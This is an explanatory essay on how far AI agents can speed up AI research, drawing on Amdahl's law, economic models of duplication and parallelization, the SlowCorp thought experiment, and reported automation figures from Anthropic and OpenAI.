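Anthropic tried a small version of such a team in April 2026. It gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing their findings. Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

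That is good evidence that agents can divide up a research problem and build on one another's results. But humans chose the problem and designed the scoring, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. The 800 hours were the combined total for all the agents, so the experiment was much shorter than a company's multi-year projects.

Copies share the same training, so they are more likely than a varied human staff to all miss the same things. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs ended either in success every time or in failure every time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Counting each copy as another person therefore greatly overstates how many independent opinions the company has, and a promising idea may go unexplored because every copy dismisses it for the same bad reason.

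A developer could create some variety by giving copies different instructions, information or further training, or by mixing in models from other developers. But it would lose part of the advantage of identical workers, because the workers would no longer share all their skills or be as likely to interpret a note the same way.

Adding copies cannot always make up for a lack of ability either. Standard economic models of research count workers in units of efficiency, so enough weak researchers equal one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates the range of tasks AI can do from the amount of work it can do on them, and extra copies increase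 only the amount of work.

Large groups also have to keep track of their own work. If each of 100,000 copies wrote a 100-token note every day and read everyone else's, each would read about 10 million tokens a day, twenty times what the models in Chan and colleagues' benchmark wrote in a working day. Human firms avoid this with layers of management. If every manager has ten subordinates, 100,000 workers need five layers, and a discovery at the bottom reaches the top after five rounds of summary. AI workers could search a common record instead, but they would still have to know what to search for. Splitting a job between two agents may halve the time, but it doesn't halve the total number of tokens, and both agents must use some tokens to follow each other's work.

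People currently do much of this coordination. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures. The specialists OpenAI questioned said the key ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people.

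### Software projects and research projects

The clearest case of AI agents finishing work that would normally take a team a long time comes from software. In July 2026, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. One engineer supervised the agents, which worked in about 50 workflows, or automated sequences of tasks.

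The project required the agents to divide up a large program, keep the parts compatible and repair what didn't fit. Anyone who argues that AI agents cannot cooperate on anything large now has to explain why these agents could.

A port is also unusually well suited to such a group. The old program defines what the new one should do, so an agent can run both and compare the results. Many parts can go to different agents from the start, and a mistake in one of them often shows up quickly as an error or a failed test. Much of what the agents need to remember is in the code itself. The engineer also set the goal before the agents began, and it did not change during the 11 days.

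Some AI research has these features. A researcher who makes a training program run faster, for example, can time the new version and check that it gives the same answers. Other parts of the work have no old program to compare with. Researchers may not learn for months whether they chose a good direction, and a failed experiment can mean that the idea was wrong, the test was badly designed or the model was too small.

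METR's November update included some work of this less checkable kind. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, and models have overtaken people on many others within a year or two. But a company of copies would have to make such judgements throughout its ten years. If the copies all made the same poor choice, thousands of them could spend subjective years building on it before an experiment exposed the mistake.

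## How much of AI research machines do, and what the rest costs

A developer could guard against such mistakes by leaving the important judgements to people, but it would then have to wait for them. Suppose a set of advances would take human researchers ten years, or 120 months, and 1% of that time is spent on decisions left to people. Even if AI did everything else instantly, those decisions would take 1.2 months, so the decade of research would not fit into a month, however many copies of the AI the developer ran.

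A simple formula gives the speed-up for any degree of automation:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

Here *a* is the share of the original working time spent on tasks AI has taken over, and *s* is how many times faster AI does them. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

| Share automated (*a*) | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
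|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI did its share of the work instantly, automating the first 90% would cut the 120 months to 12, and automating the next nine percentage points would cut them to 1.2. Each step makes the research ten times faster, so those nine points matter as much to the final speed as the first 90%. Fitting the decade into a year requires automating at least 90% of the work, and fitting it into a month requires about 99.2%.

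### When a company reorganises the work

The formula assumes that the tasks stay the same, happen one after another, and take people as long as before for their share. A company can change all three. People can plan the next experiment while agents run the current one, although this overlap saves little time once the agents are very fast. Staff who no longer write code can help with the remaining work. A team can also replace some judgement with trial and error, having agents test all ten ideas instead of spending a week choosing among them, if it has enough chips.

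The work left to people can also grow. As its staff produced more code, Anthropic found that human code review became a new bottleneck, and employees working with AI came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. If AI takes over 80% of the work but its output doubles the time people need for the other 20%, the maximum speed-up falls from 5 times to 2.5 times.

Machines can do some of the checking too. Claude now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on Anthropic's figures, one system that monitors the company's agents flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most serious. The human workload need not grow with the number of agents, but people see only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

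Economists have studied the same problem as one of *weak links*. If a product needs all of its components, the worst one limits its value, however good the others are. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this idea to a laboratory with a fixed budget, which it can move between people and machines as AI improves. Like Tadepalli's model, his treats the range of tasks AI can do separately from how well it does them. If AI becomes infinitely good at its tasks, the greatest initial speed-up is

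$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho\,(1-m)}\right)^{(\theta-1)/\theta}$$

where *ρ* is the share of their present tasks that people keep and *m* is the share of the budget that the laboratory spent on machines at the start. The parameter *θ* is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more the weakest task holds back the rest.

In Jones's main example, *m* is one third and *θ* is −1. If AI automates a quarter of people's tasks, research goes at most 4 times as fast. If it automates 90% of them, the limit is 225 times, far above the 10 times that Amdahl's law gives.

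Most of the difference comes from moving staff. When people keep only a tenth of their tasks, the delay from human work falls to a tenth. If the whole staff then moves to those tasks, and each task goes ten times as fast with ten times the labour, the delay falls by another factor of ten. Together these make research 100 times faster. The remaining factor of 2.25 comes from perfecting the work that machines already did.

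Jones assumes for simplicity that people are equally productive at every task. This is hardly plausible for the last tasks in AI research, since ten programmers cannot choose a research direction ten times as fast as one experienced scientist. The limit also falls when slow tasks hold back the rest more. At the extreme, where research moves only as fast as its slowest task, Jones's formula gives a limit of 15 instead of 225 for the same 90% automation. When the last tasks need rare skills, Amdahl's law is probably the better guide.

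The share of tasks that AI performs is also a poor measure of progress by itself. Jones points out that if machines are only just worth their cost, giving them more tasks doesn't speed up research.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because some of Claude's code isn't counted and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

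The formula needs a share of working time, so putting in 80% doesn't show that Anthropic works up to five times as fast. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. If writing code had taken 40% of their time, 80% of that would be 32% of the job, and the greatest possible speed-up would be about 1.5 times.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, guessed in a post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has very little value. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

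Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more of AI research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided the work into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Older lists of job tasks were too broad for this. According to Epoch AI, the closest entry in one widely used list begins with analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software.

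At level 3 of the scale, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, nobody needs to be involved. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

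If the 26% took people no time, and nothing else got faster, research would speed up by a factor of 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because people may also work faster on tasks they share with Claude. If the work Claude leads went ten times as fast, the 64% at level 3 went twice as fast, and the remaining 10% didn't change, research would speed up by a factor of about 2.2, mostly because of the shared work. Those speeds are invented, as the published index gives only shares of work.

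The ratings have weaknesses too. Anthropic's own models made them from Slack messages and other work records, and a model may overrate work that a similar model did. Decisions that people make in conversation or while thinking alone may leave hardly any record. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but the tasks that Claude leads first are probably the easiest to hand over, so it would be unwise to extrapolate the trend to 99%.

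The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, three times Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for the staff of all frontier AI companies. Claude still led only about a quarter of the work, so a shortage of copies clearly wasn't what kept its share down.

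OpenAI has set its goals in terms of job titles. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a required success rate or a limit on how much help the system may have.

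Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counted only sessions in which Claude clearly succeeded without corrections, but another copy of Claude judged them. The companies' tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

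By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work, using Epoch AI's categories, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. This may understate the agents' part in planning, since deciding to drop a project takes far fewer words than coding it. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a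 system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

### Whether the research itself goes faster

In a March 2026 poll, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated their output with Claude Mythos Preview relative to their output without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, warns that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

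Even if the staff were right, AI progress might not be four times as fast. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold speed-up of labour as the equivalent of having a company's employees work five times as fast. It adds that research might speed up by less, because labour is only one of its inputs.

Overall progress speeds up by less than staff productivity does, but how much less is in dispute. Anthropic estimated that it would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a productivity gain of about 40 times and finds that implausible. It guesses that making staff about five times faster would be enough, and expects the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group,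 to give a figure of around eight.

A fourfold gain would therefore bring Anthropic close to doubling its pace by Redwood's estimate, but leave it far short by Anthropic's own. The Redwood post's title says that a real fourfold gain would radically shorten its author's forecasts for advanced AI. Both conversions are estimates, so the survey is weak evidence for either side, even if the staff answered it accurately.

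METR's review also criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI research could accelerate a lot before full automation. The formula supports this criticism, since automating 90% of the work could make research almost ten times faster if AI did its part quickly enough. That speed-up would change a company drastically, but it would still be too small to fit a decade's work into a few weeks.

More direct signs of acceleration are hard to interpret. In August 2026, each active experimenter at OpenAI ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI had acquired much more computing power, so agents do not account for the whole increase. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Agents seem to have helped researchers solve these problems faster, but faster troubleshooting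 does not necessarily lead to faster AI progress.

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Most of what outsiders know comes from information companies choose to release.

### The tasks that resist

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about which parts of their work machines might take over. They expected choosing research directions and interpreting results to be harder to automate than writing code, fixing errors and monitoring training runs, because the first two require deep reasoning in new situations. According to Epoch AI's summary of the interviews, forming a hypothesis is quick and testing it takes much longer, but research depends on both.

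All eight interviewees expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation. Only two thought that agents would turn a researcher's plain-language description into working code and experiments within that time. Two others expected only modest effects, and one participant called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound. By May 2026, less than two years later, an Anthropic employee said that humans usually came up with the ideas, while models implemented, tested and evaluated them about ten times faster than before. The interviewees were roughly right about which work would be automated first, but most underestimated how quickly it would happen.

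Some tasks have moved from one group to the other. Owen's interviewees were unsure whether AI could do *performance engineering*, which includes making programs use less time or memory. Anthropic tests this by giving Claude code that trains a small model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs would speed up much less, but the comparison with the human is fair.

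As in the Bun port, an agent can check every attempt at this task. Even messy problems can have a clear test. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some brief text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the cause, doing two or three days' work in about two hours. But such checks don't guarantee success. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

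Judgement about what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the human's choice. It rated suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, better than the human's choice 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

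These figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company had picked moments when the human chose badly. When it repeated the test with 127 moments at which the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better than the human's choice only about 20% of the time. A researcher in the middle of a project can't know which kind of moment it is. The improvement between models is still good evidence that AI is getting better at small research decisions. The test doesn't cover choosing a direction for the next two years, because nobody can judge that choice by the end of a session.

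### Whether judgement stays the bottleneck

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even if it never learns to choose good research directions. New ideas that change the field arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make systems larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. People could spend most of their time setting directions, which is less than 10% of the work, while Claude handled the rest.

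If people keep 1% of the original work, the formula limits the speedup to 100 times, so a decade of research would take at least five weeks. If they keep 9%, the limit is about 11 times, and the decade would take at least eleven months. Both are fast by ordinary standards but too slow for the shortest timescale in the company picture.

It also assumes that people can judge as well and as quickly as before when machines do everything else. Owen's interviewees suggested that researchers may need to know the implementation in detail, and people who no longer write the code could lose that knowledge. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. If people have to catch up on what the agents have done before deciding anything, their share of the work grows again.

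Another possibility is that AI learns research judgement as it has learned other skills. Anthropic compares it with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, which AI systems at first could not do and later did well. A developer could train a model on its records of many past experiments, each with an idea and a result, to predict which ideas will work. Some evidence suggests that this is feasible. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed.

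There is much less recorded data on large decisions. A company makes few of them, learns the results slowly, and seldom finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Anthropic accepts that it is unclear whether today's training methods could produce the judgement these decisions need. Chan and colleagues report a model in which sufficiently fast automation can cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate, but the model covers research on chips as well as software. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. The evidence so far favours the view that AI can learn to make small, frequent decisions, but there is little evidence on whether it can learn to make rare, large ones.

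Some researchers doubt that AI could make a decade's progress in a few weeks, even if it also took over the large decisions. In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a company where 30 AI copies replaced each employee. Each copy had the employee's skills and thought 30 times as fast, and computing power kept growing at its recent rate.

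Three of the researchers estimated how long ten years of ordinary progress would then take. One said four or five years, another said three or four, and the third said one or two. The most optimistic of the five expected 60 years of progress in three years, or a decade every six months. The sample was only five people, drawn from the interviewers' own contacts and interviewed before coding agents became common. All of them stressed how uncertain they were.

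The five researchers disagreed about how much better judgement would help. Two thought that better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by only 10% to 15%, while two others expected that part to go at least twice as fast. One argued that many people already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so AI that picked them more often could gain a lot. But most of the five agreed that the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, which a company cannot remove by automating its staff.

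## What more and faster researchers would add

The researchers Forethought interviewed had to imagine a workforce that no company has ever had, and it is easier to imagine a company losing staff. Chan and colleagues expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed, which suggests that more and faster researchers would speed it up. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) develops this comparison with three imaginary companies. Greenblatt wrote most of the post and made its estimates.

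### Three companies with the same computing power

NormalCorp resembles a frontier AI company of the near future. SlowCorp is a much weaker version of it, and AutomatedCorp has handed all its AI research to AI.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a frontier AI company | Typical of a frontier AI company that has expanded fast | World's 100 best |
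| Chips (H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp has 10 million chips for one calendar year, during which each of its 200,000 copies does 50 subjective years of work. About a fifth of the chips run the copies, which leaves the rest for experiments and training.

SlowCorp has as much computing power in total as NormalCorp, but only a fifth of the staff, about a fiftieth of the time and none of the best people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in at most a tenth of a year, about five weeks. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, with 50 times the working time, 50 times the staff and only world-class researchers. AutomatedCorp should therefore outperform NormalCorp by at least as much as NormalCorp outperforms SlowCorp, unless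 extra labour stops being useful at about the level companies have today.

Greenblatt concludes that full automation would make *algorithmic progress* at least ten times as fast. Algorithmic progress means getting the same AI performance from less computing power, or better performance from the same amount. His best guess is a speed-up of about 20 times, which matches the most optimistic estimate from Forethought's interviewees, who were considering a somewhat smaller workforce. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect automation to speed up progress only a little.

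Even the best-guess speed-up would not produce a decade of algorithmic progress in one month, which requires 120 times the normal rate. AutomatedCorp supplies 10 million work-years of labour in a calendar year, so it would complete the example company's million work-years in about five weeks. But ten years of algorithmic progress would still take six months at 20 times the normal rate, and a year at ten times.

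Even a speed-up of 10 or 20 times might not come immediately, because the first expert-level systems could be expensive to run. Greenblatt says that AutomatedCorp could represent a later point, after running costs have fallen.

### When extra researchers repeat one another's work

Fifty times as many researchers will not make fifty times as many discoveries, because some of them will do the same work. Economists usually express this with an exponent, λ:

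$$\text{rate of progress} \propto S^{\lambda}$$

Here *S* is the amount of research labour working at one time. The *duplication penalty*, λ, is at most 1, and a lower value means more waste. Tadepalli uses its common name in economics, the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast.

| λ | 5 times the staff | 50 times the staff | 1,000 times the staff |
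|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 3.3 | 19 | 178 |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 15 | 126 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 7.9 |

Nobody has a reliable value of λ for AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 in a calculation about technological progress in general. The lowest value Greenblatt has come across is about 0.4, which he believes comes from studies of software engineering.

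The comparison might not hold if the penalty grew with the size of the staff, because going from 4,000 researchers to 200,000 would then help less than going from 800 to 4,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to expect this. A growing population of AI researchers could first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving those that are harder to share out.

Greenblatt allowed for this problem when he chose the numbers. SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff as NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. If λ is 0.7 for the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, the extra staff are worth a factor of 5 to the power 0.7, or about 3.1. If λ is 0.3 for the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, they are worth 50 to the power 0.3, or about 3.2. The two steps are therefore about equal even if the penalty is much worse for the larger one.

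With this correction, AutomatedCorp's extra staff contribute a factor of only about 3, while speed contributes a factor of 50. If speed counted in full, the two together would make research 160 times faster, before any gain from better researchers. The guess of 20 already reflects a large reduction from that figure, presumably because AutomatedCorp has no more computing power for experiments than NormalCorp.

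In the comments on the post, one reader warned that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times, and that the difficulty of managing the groups and combining their results might grow faster than the number of groups. The commenter accepted the general argument but thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt agreed that such penalties could be severe, but replied that even with λ at 0.4, the extra workers would be equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed, which is small compared with the fiftyfold increase that AutomatedCorp also has.

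His estimate therefore depends mostly on the copies' speed, which a developer cannot increase just by adding chips. A company with 200,000 copies that worked no faster than people would get the factor of 3, plus any gain from the copies' quality.

### Whether SlowCorp is a fair comparison

People can do very little in a week because they need time to learn where a project stands, and they lose more time with every interruption. A year of work is therefore worth more than 52 separate weeks. Greenblatt accepts that this makes SlowCorp look worse than it should, and he suggests giving its staff two weeks instead, with the same total computing power. He adds that, for the same reason, 50 years of work may be worth more than 50 times one year, though he expects the difference to be smaller.

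A week is also too short for large training runs, and adding chips doesn't shorten them in proportion, because the chips have to exchange data. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore this problem and to imagine, if it helps, that SlowCorp's chips run 50 times as fast.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* proposed a modified example, "SlowCorp-v2", which has 200,000 chips for 50 years, like AutomatedCorp, but only 200 hours of work spread evenly over that time. The commenter expected it to do much better than the original SlowCorp but still much worse than AutomatedCorp. The change doesn't affect the direction of the argument, but it weakens the tenfold estimate, because some of SlowCorp's failure came from rushed training runs rather than a shortage of labour.

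Another commenter objected that AI companies have developed their methods for their current ratio of staff to chips. NormalCorp has 2,500 chips per researcher and SlowCorp has 625,000, which is more than today's researchers would hardly know how to use. A company that had always had SlowCorp's ratio would have learned to finish large training runs in a day and would have automated much more of its testing. It would probably be slower than today's companies, but far faster than a SlowCorp starting with today's methods.

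SlowCorp is therefore held back both by too little labour and by methods that don't fit its situation, and only the first has a counterpart in AutomatedCorp's gains. The commenter thought AutomatedCorp would have plenty of time to adapt its own methods, but could not guess how well SlowCorp would do if it adapted its methods. The objection still holds, and it removes much of the support for any particular estimate of the speed-up from automation, though it doesn't show that the speed-up would be small.

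An economist might object that companies already balance their spending between staff and chips, so losing most of the staff would do more harm than adding staff would do good. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat on a fixed area of land, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times the water would hardly improve it. He doubts that AI research is so finely balanced. The computing power available for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current era of AI in 2012, and research has progressed throughout. Companies also cannot hire much faster or much better employees at any salary, so their mix of staff and chips is not entirely a choice.

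The history of computing power is weaker evidence than it looks because the increase took more than a decade, which gave researchers time to change their methods, whereas automation could multiply research labour within months. One commenter also argued that progress may depend on the number of experiments run near the largest scale of the day, a number that has not grown in the same way. Greenblatt replied, with low confidence, that smaller experiments should still be informative, or that a company could aim for smaller models that it could test more often. Who is right depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments, which cannot be determined by comparing staff sizes.

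SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp gains many more researchers of a kind that NormalCorp already has in small numbers. If a few outstanding people produce most of the progress, the loss would hurt SlowCorp badly and the gain would help AutomatedCorp much less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives this worry some support. One researcher interviewed for it said that most research ideas are mediocre and a minority have a very large effect. Two others thought that AI could easily produce many ideas and that the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad.

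Greenblatt acknowledges the asymmetry. A fairer version would make every researcher at SlowCorp worse and every researcher at AutomatedCorp better by the same amount, so AutomatedCorp's best would be well beyond any human. He avoided it because it is harder to imagine, and because he expects the first automated workforce to look more like many copies of an excellent researcher. The objection still applies to that workforce, because its best researchers would be much faster than NormalCorp's but no better.

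### The slow aliens

Greenblatt's most general reply uses another thought experiment. Suppose some aliens have as much computing power as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and their best AI researchers are only as good as our median researcher. To them, a human AI company would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. They could raise the same doubts about whether faster and better researchers would help much, but they would be wrong if SlowCorp would do much worse than NormalCorp.

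We could be in the aliens' position. A sceptic who denies this needs evidence about AI research itself, such as an experiment showing that extra labour loses its value at about the present level. A general expectation that returns must diminish somewhere isn't enough, because the aliens could have held it too. Greenblatt doubts that anyone could know AI research well enough to be confident, without testing what happens when the amount of labour changes, that companies already use their chips almost as well as possible.

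The example of the aliens is a good answer to anyone who thinks today's level of labour is special. But it doesn't show that every step brings the same gain, because returns could fall gradually. Suppose the step from the aliens' level to ours makes research ten times faster, the next step of the same size makes it five times faster, and the one after that two and a half times. No level is special in this case, but anyone who expected the next gain to equal the last would always guess too high.

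Greenblatt assumes a decline of this kind for the number of researchers when he lets λ fall from 0.7 to 0.3. He does not assume one for their speed, although the comparison between a week, a year and 50 years gives no reason to treat speed differently. His argument makes a large initial speed-up plausible, but the figures of 10 and 20 are still guesses.

### A ceiling on parallel research

Even a severe duplication penalty puts no upper limit on the rate of progress. With λ at 0.3, a million times as many researchers would still make research about 63 times faster. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that this cannot be right. The report accompanies a more technical paper on the limits to how far R&D can be parallelized.

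Trammell criticizes the standard models of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, for example, argues that AI progress would be much faster soon after full automation, because companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Trammell also expects a great acceleration, but he rejects the assumption that each further doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

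He illustrates the problem with the example of raising a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at the same time, but somebody would have to build the simulator first.

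Trammell uses the term *parallelization technology* for everything that helps researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and put the results together. Anthropic's software for teams of agents is one example. In his model, the scarcer of the two inputs sets the limit:

$$\text{effective research input} = \min(S, P)$$

*S* is the supply of research labour and other inputs, and *P* is the most that existing parallelization technology can use at once. When *S* is greater than *P*, additional researchers contribute nothing until the technology improves.

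The result depends on how fast *P* grows once AI takes over the research. If *P* keeps up with the supply of research inputs, the standard models are right. If it grows more slowly than those inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't claim to know which is true of AI research, and says hardly anyone has studied the question.

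Trammell thinks parallelization technology (*P*) has usually kept pace in the past, so a shortage of researchers mattered more than limits on how many could work together. This makes historical data a poor guide to what would happen if the number of researchers suddenly grew a thousandfold. But automation would also raise *P*. Since AI copies need no training and share their work easily, he expects that the number of researchers who can work together could make a large one-time jump.

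Later improvements might come from making the copies less alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and he expects that AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones.

A ceiling on the number of useful copies would hurt a company that relied on many copies more than one that relied on fast copies. Suppose a company could use only 20,000 copies well when it first automated its research. At AutomatedCorp, the other 180,000 copies would be idle or redundant. With λ at 0.3, the gain from its extra staff would fall from a factor of 3.2 to 1.6, but its copies would still work fifty times as fast. A company that relied on 20 million copies working at human pace would lose almost all of its expected gain.

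### Whether speed gets round the ceiling

Running a copy faster avoids much of the coordination that adding more copies would require. If a proof or a piece of code takes one person a year of uninterrupted thought, a copy at AutomatedCorp finishes it in about a week. A company that reached the limit on useful copies could use its chips to run fewer of them faster, as far as the hardware allows.

Experiments, however, can run only as fast as the chips allow. Trammell points out that some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at the same time but do not shorten each one. A company also cannot avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion adjustable numbers would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each number could take only two values.

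A copy that does 50 years of work in a calendar year can do twelve and a half years of work during a three-month training run. Making the copies faster gives them more time to think between results, but the results do not arrive any sooner. One commenter on Greenblatt's post thought the returns to thinking longer about the next experiment would fall quickly. Researchers acquire much of their judgement from experiments, so copies that think for subjective years without new results may have little to improve their judgement with.

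Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit on AI improving AI. In his model, an improvement speeds up research only once it is part of a finished successor system. If each small gain leads to one twice as large in the next generation, and each generation takes three months, the gains can double at most every three months, however fast the research itself becomes. A developer that wants faster growth has to shorten the development cycle.

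Making researchers faster avoids the limit set by coordination, but experiments still limit progress. Speed helps most with theory, programming and analyzing existing results, and least with ideas that only a long training run can test.

### What experiments with agents have found

Researchers can use AI agents to measure the returns to extra workers directly, at least on a small scale. *Agensh* (2026) reports an experiment in which up to 128 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to recreate existing software. On average across five projects, one agent's program passed 19.3% of the tests, compared with 20.7% for eight agents, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. For one of the projects, the document converter pandoc, the experiment went up to 1,024 agents, and the pass rate rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

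The pass rate was still rising at a thousand agents, so the experiment found no hard ceiling, but the last eightfold increase in agents raised it by only about four points. Recreating a program, like the Bun port, is also easier to divide up than most research. The pass rates don't translate into a value of λ, since the remaining tests may be harder than those the agents have already passed.

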